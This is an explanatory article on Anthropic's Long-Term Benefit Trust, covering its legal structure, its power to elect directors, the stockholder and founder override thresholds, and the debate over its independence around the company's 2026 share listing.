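# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the debate over its independence

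## What the Trust is and why Anthropic created it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees who elect a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and do not sit on its board. Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023 as a way to make its directors answerable to someone besides investors while the company builds a technology it thinks could bring enormous benefits or threaten humanity. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, have argued about the Trust ever since. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 added new documents to the debate.

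Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They include the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that the founders left OpenAI partly because they feared it was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research. People who leave a company for that reason can expect to be asked what will stop their own from going the same way once investors have put in billions.

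In an ordinary corporation, the board of directors picks and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock. Anthropic argued that every mechanism that holds directors accountable therefore pushes them toward the stockholders' financial interests.

### The gap in the public benefit corporation

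Anthropic's first answer was its legal form, a for-profit company called a public benefit corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit. The company names that benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state. Anthropic's 2021 charter named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." The programmer Willison (2026) compared the filings and found that later versions, up to 2024, refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, also uses the newer wording.

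In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth. According to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by turning him down, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police a public square. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public square as well.

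However, no one from the public would have overseen the directors, and Anthropic said it wanted to close this gap. In its view, the public benefit corporation form lets directors legally weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to consider it. The statute largely supports this view. On paper, directors must balance the public benefit against other interests (the statute uses "shall"), but they owe no duty to outsiders on account of that benefit. A balancing decision meets the legal standard if it is informed and disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

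Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balancing. For a private company, the Delaware Code requires 2% of the outstanding shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and 2% of that is $7.6 billion. Once a company's shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth of stock is enough. The listing therefore allowed many more investors to sue, but a member of the public who believes that Anthropic is endangering the world still can't sue under this law without buying enough stock.

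Anthropic argues that this matters more for AI than for a product like eyewear because of externalities, which are the harms and benefits of a deal to people who never agreed to it. Pollution is the standard example. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size, from national security risks to economic disruption, before laws and social norms could catch up.

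Anthropic expected the Trust to intervene in extreme events and in decisions such as whether to evaluate a new model carefully for catastrophic risks or rush it to market first. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, where it saw public benefit and profit as mostly aligned. On this reasoning, the trustees could stay quiet for years and still be doing their job, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Trust is working.

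### The design announced in 2023

Only stockholders can discipline directors, so Anthropic created a new kind of stockholder, the Trust. The idea dates from 2021, when the documents for Anthropic's Series A funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee." The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan and revise it. At the close of its Series C round, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. The Trust cannot sell this stock and receives no dividends on it, according to a Vox report quoted in *Anthropic Observations*.

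Class T stock lets the trustees elect and remove directors, one out of five at first and eventually a majority. It also entitles them to advance notice of certain major corporate actions. The board still makes the big decisions about AI, and the trustees influence those decisions by choosing directors. In the same round, Anthropic also added a board seat for the Series C and later investors to fill.

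*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest early account of the Trust's legal structure. The three were among the lawyers who designed the Trust, working as Anthropic's outside counsel, so theirs is an inside view, but it is more specific than the company's own. The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it has a goal in place of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries, such as grandchildren for whom a trustee manages a family's money, can go to court if the trustee neglects them. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) makes a purpose trust valid even though no identifiable person benefits from it, and lets the people who write its terms appoint someone to enforce it.

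Anthropic itself can enforce the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention nobody who could take the trustees to court on the public's behalf. The Trust therefore has the same gap that Anthropic identified in the public benefit corporation. If the trustees neglect the public, the parties with a right to complain are the company and its investors.

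The Trust has the same purpose as the company. Trustees have to make sure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. This job is broader than preventing AI disasters, and a trustee who used the position only to slow AI development would arguably be misunderstanding the role.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after what the company described as a year of searching and interviews. After that, the trustees were to elect their own successors, which Morley and colleagues compare to the way the directors of a nonprofit hospital replace themselves. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, though Morley and colleagues describe no company veto. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, later joined the Trust, Anthropic likewise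 wrote that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic."

Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers present this as a form of accountability, because the trustees regularly reassess one another. But a trustee who falls out with the others can also lose their seat within a year, which might discourage dissent.

Anthropic and its lawyers both called the arrangement an experiment. Anthropic said it was not ready to hold the Trust up as an example for others and wanted to see how it worked. A safeguard against commercial pressure has to be hard to undo, but a first attempt at anything this unusual will probably need fixing, so Anthropic compromised in two ways. The Trust's power would grow in stages, leaving time for corrections while the company was young. And although most changes to the Trust would need the trustees' agreement, a "failsafe" would let a large enough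 supermajority of stockholders make changes without it. Anthropic justified the failsafe by the Trust's novelty, while Morley and colleagues said more bluntly that it protects stockholders against the trustees.

### Effective altruism and Anthropic's origins

Much of the distrust has more to do with the effective altruism (EA) circles that Anthropic and several of its first trustees came from than with these rules. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Its members are known for giving to charities backed by strong evidence, such as those that hand out malaria nets, and many came to see reducing the risks of advanced AI as an equally good or better use of money.

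The effective altruism movement has close personal links to Anthropic. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded two of the movement's main institutions: GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Mathews and Goldman reported that Karnofsky once shared a home with Dario Amodei and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. Dario Amodei has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Ben Mann, another co-founder of Anthropic, explained in a 2019 blog post why he identified as an effective altruist. Transformer, a news site that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice the combined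 number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab.

Much of Anthropic's early money also came from people connected to effective altruism (EA). According to the entry on Anthropic at the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million Series A in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of EA's largest donors, led the $580 million Series B. FTX collapsed in 2022, and its Anthropic shares were sold to help repay its customers, so that stake no longer gives anyone in the movement a say. But in 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, represented the Series A investors on Anthropic's board.

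The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired that she does not identify with the term and finds it somewhat outdated. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* quoted the interview in 2025, listed most of the connections above and called it dishonest to suggest that the ties were weak. The post is persuasive on the facts, since a founder's choice of label does not change who funded or staffed the company. An Anthropic employee who replied agreed that the company was far more "EA-flavored" than almost any other large firm. The employee also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists, so membership in the movement is a poor guide to how friendly someone will be to the company.

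### The founding trustees

Anthropic named five founding trustees in 2023. Their posts at the time were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair: chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organization.
- Kanika Bahl: chief executive and president of Evidence Action, a charity that runs health programs in poor countries.
- Jason Matheny: chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government on defense and other policy.
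- Paul Christiano: founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend.
- Zach Robinson: interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, part of a federation of effective altruism projects.

Only Christiano worked as a technical AI researcher. Robinson's employer was clearly an effective altruism organization, while Shah and Bahl worked in global health, the field for which the movement first became known.

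### Power and willingness

One doubt about the Trust is whether the trustees could enforce a decision that Anthropic's investors or founders disliked. Stein-Perlman raised this doubt in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, writing that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything against stockholders' wishes. The answer depends on legal documents, some of which are still private.

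The other doubt is whether the trustees would be willing to oppose management. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, the trustees consult the company before they pick anyone else, and some of them moved in the same circles as its founders. They might hold a secure majority of the board seats and never use it against management. No charter can settle that, so the evidence has to come from who the trustees are and how they have used their votes.

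After reading Anthropic's filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. On how the trustees would use the power they have, Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

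## What the Trust can do and what it has done

The trustees vote for directors, receive notice of certain major steps and advise Anthropic's leadership. Executives and their staff decide how to build, price and release Claude. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly denied in the S-1 that the Trust or its trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

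Four days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article (published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026) described a more powerful Trust, whose trustees could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The two accounts are compatible if the trustees block decisions through the directors they elect, but a direct veto would be a much stronger power.

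### Electing and removing directors

The certificate of incorporation gives the Trust its power to elect directors, which now covers four of the seven board seats. According to the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the Trust's Class T stock carries no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally, such as shareholder proposals. The co-founders' Class F share carries a majority of the votes on those matters and in elections for the other three seats.

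A Trust-elected director has the same balancing duty as every other director. The trustees cannot tell a director how to vote, for example on whether to release a particular model. They can replace a director whose votes they dislike, but that is a clumsy way to influence a launch that may be days away.

The trustees' choice of directors is also constrained. One of their four directors is a "designated" director. If the trustees choose someone for that seat, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. This comes from *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch report. The Trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own, and it needs the approval of the committee or the employees to fill the fourth, which would give it a majority.

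Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder, sits on that committee and can help contest the trustees' choice. She is allowed to serve partly because of the trustees' own voting power. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts a "controlled company." Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has power over most of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on the filing.

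Private agreements may add further limits. Shortly before the listing, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI safety, examined the certificate in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. According to loops, the text implies that the Trust has signed a "Voting Agreement," which was not public. The writer speculated that it might bind the Trust to elect directors in certain ways. Start-ups often sign such agreements with their investors to settle who fills which seat. Still, an outsider can't fully describe the Trust's voting power without knowing what it promised.

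Older versions of the certificate also limited what a bare majority of directors could approve. Certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred stockholders, who were mainly investors. Even with every seat filled, the Trust's directors could not have approved such a matter on their own, because three directors out of five is 60% and four out of seven is 57%. loops found that this rule was gone from the certificate by October 2026, but suspected that a private agreement still gave the investors' director some special powers.

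### From one seat to a majority

Morley and colleagues explained that under the 2023 plan, the Trust would choose one director, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven, so a majority then required four directors.

The trustees' first appointee to Anthropic's board was Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, who joined in 2024. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who served in the first Trump administration, joined in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April. The other directors throughout 2026 were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

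| Date | Change | Trust-elected directors | Other directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Kreps and Hastings in office | 2 | 3 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins | 3 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 | 3 |

Anthropic did not always make clear who had chosen a director. It said that the Trust appointed Kreps and Narasimhan, but its announcement about Liddell said only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board. By elimination, loops worked out that the Trust must have chosen Liddell.

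Anthropic's later statement supports the view that the Trust elected Liddell. When Narasimhan joined the board, the company announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were only three of the seven directors, so the claim is true only if Liddell counts as the fourth. Anthropic may have left the Trust out of the Liddell announcement by oversight, but electing directors is the trustees' main job, and readers could not tell from the announcement that they had done so.

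Anthropic had promised a Trust-elected majority by September 2027, and it announced one on April 14, 2026, about 17 months early. Critics still thought the trustees were slow to fill their seats. The schedule also depended on fundraising, and Anthropic raised money very quickly, so the trustees may have gained the right to fill some seats well before they used it. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote in a 2026 online comment that the Trust had "kinda" elected a majority.

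### An empty seat and a tied vote

The majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trustees did not promptly elect a successor, which left three Trust-elected directors and three others on the seven-seat board.

Suppose the three Trust-elected directors want to delay a new model for more safety testing, and the other three want to release it. On most boards a tied motion fails, so the result would depend on the wording of the motion. A tie on "approve the release" would stop the model, while a tie on "delay the release" would let it go ahead. But under the certificate that loops read, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote, so Dario Amodei could release the model under either motion. If the board also had a fourth Trust-elected director who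 favored the delay, the delay would win four to three.

The conflict-of-interest condition limits this power, so Amodei presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal. The example also assumes that directors vote in blocs according to who elected them, and there is no public evidence that they do. Razavi might want more testing, for example, or Hastings might want to launch.

The seat was still empty in late October, five months after Kreps left, according to 凤凰网's summary of the TechCrunch report. Earlier that month loops had written that the trustees "should really get on filling that vacant seat." It is unclear why they took so long. The Trust was itself short of trustees, because Cuéllar left in August to take a job at Anthropic and the trustees did not fill all their own places. There were four trustees after the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Kahn 2026,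 *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The shortage may have slowed the search, but the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by agreeing on a candidate whom the company accepted.

On November 19, the day trading began, Stokel-Walker wrote in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the Trust could appoint and remove four of the seven directors. That describes the Trust's rights but not whether anyone had taken the fourth seat. It is also unclear whether the tie-break rule survived, because loops had expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the listing to add the founders' special voting rights.

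### Advance notice

The certificate also gives the Trust a right to advance notice. Before the listing, Anthropic had to tell the Trust in advance about events such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. loops assumed the purpose was to let the trustees act through their directors if they disliked a plan.

Even with timely notice of a transfer, the trustees might lack the votes to prevent it if the board were split three to three. They could fill an empty seat or replace a director who would not oppose the transfer, but they would have to act quickly.

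The examples also involve Anthropic handing a model or control of the company to someone else. In an ordinary launch, customers use the model over the internet while Anthropic keeps the model itself, so it is not clear that a launch would count as a transfer. The right to notice may therefore be more useful in a sale or takeover than in the more frequent decisions about whether a new model is safe to release.

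### Advice and the release of models

Descriptions of the Trust's advisory role come mainly from Anthropic. When Cuéllar joined as a trustee, Anthropic wrote that the Trust advises the board and leadership on how to get the most benefit from advanced AI and reduce its risks. Kahn also reported that trustees advise on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society. Neither account mentions a duty to follow the advice.

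Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, has given the trustees a more definite role. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Trust. The board also had to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The trustees could therefore object to these decisions, but they did not make them.

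When Anthropic announced in July 2026 that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke was joining the Trust, it described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI." This is consistent with what the company told investors about management and strategy only if the check works through the board. Management can ignore the trustees' advice unless it believes that the trustees, or the directors they elected, would act in response.

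A decision about a dangerous model also might not reach the directors. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make it immediately clear who has the final say on releasing one. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law program at the University of Texas, told the reporter that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board. A board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive, so four determined directors could probably impose their decision, but they would have to know about the problem and take it up themselves.

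OpenAI has a clearer rule on this point. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee of its controlling nonprofit can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Nobody has described a comparable power for Anthropic's trustees. OpenAI's chief executive still decides first whether a model is safe enough, so that committee would also have to choose to step in.

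### Evidence of influence

The Trust most clearly affects who sits on the board and what they do there. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director, as KSL reported. The directors the trustees chose therefore hold the posts from which a director would most naturally question management about a risky model. Without the Trust, stockholders would have chosen the people in those posts.

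None of the four directors came from AI safety research. Their experience is mostly in running large companies, although Narasimhan's work in a heavily regulated industry is relevant. Anthropic credited him, as chief of Novartis, with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Management also seems to have been happy with the choices. In Anthropic's announcement, Daniela Amodei said Liddell's judgment and experience were "exactly what we seek on our board." Companies routinely praise new directors in press releases, so this doesn't show that management picked them, but it gives no sign that the trustees have used their votes to elect a critic to the board.

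There is less evidence that the trustees changed a particular decision. They reportedly meet with management, and the Financial Times is said to have reported that they encouraged a limited release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. If so, the trustees gave advice on the kind of decision the company created them for, and the company's choice matched their advice. This would be much stronger evidence of their power if management had first wanted a broad release and then backed down than if executives already favored caution and the trustees agreed with them.

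The trustees also contributed commentary to Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report. This lets them address the public directly, which matters because they do most of their work in private. But Anthropic publishes the report, and their commentary does not bind the company.

There is no publicly known case of the Trust stopping something management wanted or removing a director. Kreps, who left the board, resigned. It is unclear from the public record whether the trustees have changed plans in private meetings, where a quiet objection can be enough, or have never seriously disagreed with management.

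An open confrontation would be a harder test, and OpenAI has already been through one. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the decision. Employees revolted and investors pushed for Altman's return. Stokel-Walker recounts that he was back four days later and that most of the directors behind the firing left. Those directors had cast the votes themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to rely on the directors they had elected, who would need to withstand the same pressure.

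## Whether stockholders or founders can overrule the Trust

The rules for taking away the trustees' right to fill board seats determine how secure that right is. Anthropic kept most of those rules private when it announced the Trust, so the early debate was largely about what they might contain.

### The case that the Trust might be powerless

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The argument starts with the failsafe, which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders override the Trust. Anthropic had not disclosed the required percentage, which matters because an override might be easy at 60% and nearly impossible at 95%.

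How hard it is to reach the required percentage also depends on who holds the votes. Stein-Perlman suspected that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, controlled a large fraction of the shares. Two or three companies can agree on an override much more easily than thousands of scattered stockholders can. They might not even need to vote, because trustees who know that investors can abolish their powers may avoid upsetting those investors. An outsider couldn't tell whether the trustees were doing this or just agreed with management.

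Stein-Perlman also inferred from the secrecy that the protections were probably weak, since Anthropic would gain by publishing strong ones. This is the shakiest part of the argument. One commenter suggested that the protections might be strong and that Anthropic was worried about how a different audience would react. Investors might not have wanted a public discussion of how much five outsiders could disrupt the company, six months after OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive. But the same commenter expected Anthropic's major investors to know the terms already, and someone pointed out in another reply that the company sometimes boasted about the Trust's independence.

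The word "powerless" drew the most objections. One reader agreed with much of the post but called the word a huge overstatement, because a power constrained by law and politics is still a power. This reader would have called the Trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it, for example by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another put the chance that the Trust was powerless at probably above 10% and offered to bet. They were partly arguing about a definition, since trustees can hold real legal powers that they can use only as long as investors tolerate it.

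Stein-Perlman accepted that someone might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate. The lawyers who designed the Trust defended the failsafe on similar grounds. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees and the stockholders can amend the arrangement together, and until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could too. Only a stockholder supermajority can bypass the trustees. The required supermajority grows over time, as the company gains experience with the Trust and its technology becomes more powerful.

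Some override is easy to justify, because the trustees choose their own successors and could otherwise use their powers badly for years without breaking any rule. Giving that power to the stockholders is harder to justify, because the Trust is supposed to balance their interests.

### Amazon, Google and voting stock

Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME the same month that neither Amazon nor Google owned voting shares, so neither could elect directors and their stock would not count toward a supermajority. The Series B stock, much of which FTX had originally bought, had no votes either. A person familiar with the matter told the magazine that Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of Anthropic.

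If Israel was right, the two most obvious candidates could not override the Trust, but it remained unclear who could. Non-voting stock also concentrates voting power among the other stockholders. If 30% of a company's shares carry no votes, an investor whose voting shares make up 14% of the total has 20% of the votes.

### The thresholds in the certificate

Within weeks, Stein-Perlman bought a copy of the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. The certificate let stockholders approve changes to the Trust's rights in either of two ways. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

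| Route | Stock that votes | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, all required | Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| One combined vote | All stock with general voting rights | 75% | 85% |

The Trust's Class T stock is not counted in either route. Until November 2025, the first route required only bare majorities of the three groups. Anthropic had told the public that an override would take "sufficiently large supermajorities," which Stein-Perlman called odd and misleading if it referred to the certificate.

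An override by the combined vote needs 85% of all outstanding votes, so any block of more than 15% can defeat it. Under the earlier 75% rule, the block had to be larger than 25%. Votes that nobody casts still count toward the total, so a stockholder who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes no.

The same 151 votes might be useless against the first route, which depends on the kind of stock held. Holders of just over a quarter of the founders' stock could block an override by that route. If the seven co-founders held equal amounts, any two of them could do so. Investors with more than half of the Series A stock could also block it, so some of Anthropic's early backers from effective altruism had a say in whether this route could succeed.

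The certificate also required at least 75% of the board to approve any amendment to the Trust's rights. That meant four directors out of five, or six out of seven, so any two directors could block an amendment. Once the trustees had elected a majority of the board, stockholders could not have changed this part of the certificate without support from some of the directors the trustees had elected. Stein-Perlman thought this gave the Trust a lot of protection but warned that the Trust Agreement might offer a way around it.

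Stein-Perlman's view softened further after publication. An independent person explained that the stockholders' right to enforce the Trust, which had looked like a possible loophole, was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. Stein-Perlman could not work out from public information who held the voting shares, but tentatively concluded that the thresholds were "super reasonable." Stein-Perlman still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least let a trusted outsider read it.

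### From the certificate to the Trust Agreement

The certificate may never have let stockholders fully override the Trust. Stein-Perlman noticed that, read literally, one clause kept the Class T stock in existence until the Trust agreed to convert it, and another barred Anthropic from disempowering the Trust while that stock existed. Together, the clauses would require the trustees' consent however the stockholders voted. Stein-Perlman thought this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside.

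In October 2026, loops similarly read the newly amended certificate as letting the Trust's stock become ordinary stock only if the Trust and a supermajority of several classes of stockholders agreed. loops found nothing in it that would let other stockholders act without the Trust, and reasoned that the means of dismantling the Trust must be in the Trust Agreement.

This fits the designers' account. Morley and colleagues wrote that the certificate, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all used the same amendment procedures. If that was still true in 2026, the thresholds in the certificate were a good guide to those in the Trust Agreement. But when they summarize the stockholders' route, they do not mention board approval, the hurdle Stein-Perlman found most reassuring.

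The Trust Agreement was still private when loops wrote, but less than three weeks later Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Anthropic therefore made its agreement with the Trust public almost two and a half years after Stein-Perlman asked for it. The exhibits also include an investors' rights agreement, and loops had suspected that this kind of contract gave the investors' director special powers.

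The older thresholds cannot carry over unchanged to the listed company. One way to overrule the Trust depended on preferred stock, which start-ups normally convert into common stock when they go public. The other depended on the total number of votes, and Anthropic was about to give its founders a majority of them.

### Votes after the listing

Anthropic's public shares are its Class A stock, with one vote each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock in the filing, only one of them for sale. The others, apart from the Trust's Class T stock, are:

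- **Class F** is the co-founders' single share, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A company that the seven of them set up, called Founder LLC, holds it.
- **Class E** goes to employees other than the co-founders and votes only on a few matters.
- **Class N** has no votes except where the law requires them. Its holders are mainly strategic business partners.

The founders' share has no economic value, but it carries 50.1% of the general vote however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the public cannot outvote the founders.

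The founders have to agree among themselves to use this majority. According to 凤凰网's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, if they cannot form a majority for any reason, their votes are split in the same proportion as the ordinary stockholders' votes. If ordinary stockholders voted 60 to 40 for a proposal, the founders' votes would also split 60 to 40 and leave the result unchanged. A serious disagreement among the seven founders would give ordinary stockholders the deciding vote.

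The founders' power may also fade as they leave. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic "indefinitely" through the Class F share, but that the Trust will run it once enough of them have left.

Class N continues the policy that Israel described in 2024, and Amazon and Google are presumably among its holders. These shares generally become voting Class A stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a large sale by a partner would create new votes. Those votes would dilute the other Class A holders, but the founders would keep their 50.1%.

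### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trustees

Mowshowitz's most important claim about the Trust is that the founders can overrule it "with the employees." According to Anthropic's S-1, the Class F share does not vote on the Trust's directors, so the founders cannot overrule the Trust just by outvoting it in a board election. Employees have a role because the nominating committee can ask them to vote on the "designated" director.

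Suppose the designated director regularly sides with the founders, and the trustees try to replace that person without alleging misconduct. The nominating committee refuses, and the employees vote to keep the director. The designated director and the three directors elected mainly by the founders' votes can then outvote the Trust's other three directors, four to three. The founders and employees would have prevented the trustees from gaining a board majority without having to amend the Trust Agreement.

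This supports a limited version of Mowshowitz's claim. The founders would need the committee to refuse, the employees to back them and the designated director to side with them. If that director sided with the other Trust-elected directors instead, the trustees would have their majority and no reason to remove anyone. The founders and employees also have no comparable veto over the other three directors the Trust elects.

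The Class F share would give the founders 50.1% of the vote, enough to win any ordinary ballot, but abolishing the Trust or removing its voting rights could require a supermajority. If the 85% rule still applied and the founders' votes counted toward it, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of everyone else's votes. They would also hold more than three times the 15% needed to block an override, so outside investors could not override the Trust without their support.

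But Mowshowitz's reference to founders and employees does not match the older thresholds, which gave employees no vote of their own. If the "limited matters" on which Class E stock votes include changes to the Trust, the founders and employees might be able to override it without investors' help. The new amendment terms matter more to this question than the old 85% figure.

Either way, the employees would matter. They work for the founders, and many own shares whose value a fight with the trustees could damage. Rijo reported that their Class E stock also disappears if they join a competitor, so people who leave for a rival lose their say. Still, many joined because of Anthropic's stated mission and might not side with management. At least one employee has publicly said that abolishing the Trust without a good replacement would be a reason to resign.

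### The lesson of OpenAI's board

A governing body can also be forced to back down while keeping all its legal powers. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nobody disputed their right to do so, and they had no duty to maximize stockholders' profits. No stockholder voted to override them, but they gave way after nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). The crisis had put employees' valuable equity at risk, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wanted Altman back.

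Readers of Stein-Perlman's post disagreed about whether this made OpenAI's board powerless. One argued that the board had real power and might have succeeded under slightly different circumstances, noting that prediction markets had often put the chance of Altman's quick return well below 50% during the crisis. Another replied that the odds reflected only how little the bettors knew, and that the board might have been bound to fail because of facts they could not see, such as the strength of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. The second reader is right that the odds do not prove the board could have succeeded, but one failure is also weak evidence that every attempt would have failed.

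That weekend, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. One reason was that even directors elected by the Trust owe duties to stockholders. TIME concluded that these directors probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had. This may have reassured investors, but it would worry anyone who hoped the Trust could remove a reckless chief executive.

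TIME's conclusion probably goes too far. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could lawfully dismiss a chief executive over a serious danger to the public if they made an informed decision and had no conflict of interest. Whether the dismissal lasted would depend on employees, customers and investors, much as it did at OpenAI.

Legal scholars have worried that boards can be too weak or impossible to control. The law professor Jesse Fried criticized the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's because its members could do great damage to its owner, Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed." He thought the arrangement so ill-considered that nobody would copy it. By this reasoning, a power to override the Trust is a sensible precaution. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised Anthropic on the early design of its governance, had "great hopes"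 for the Trust but warned that even the best designs sometimes fail.

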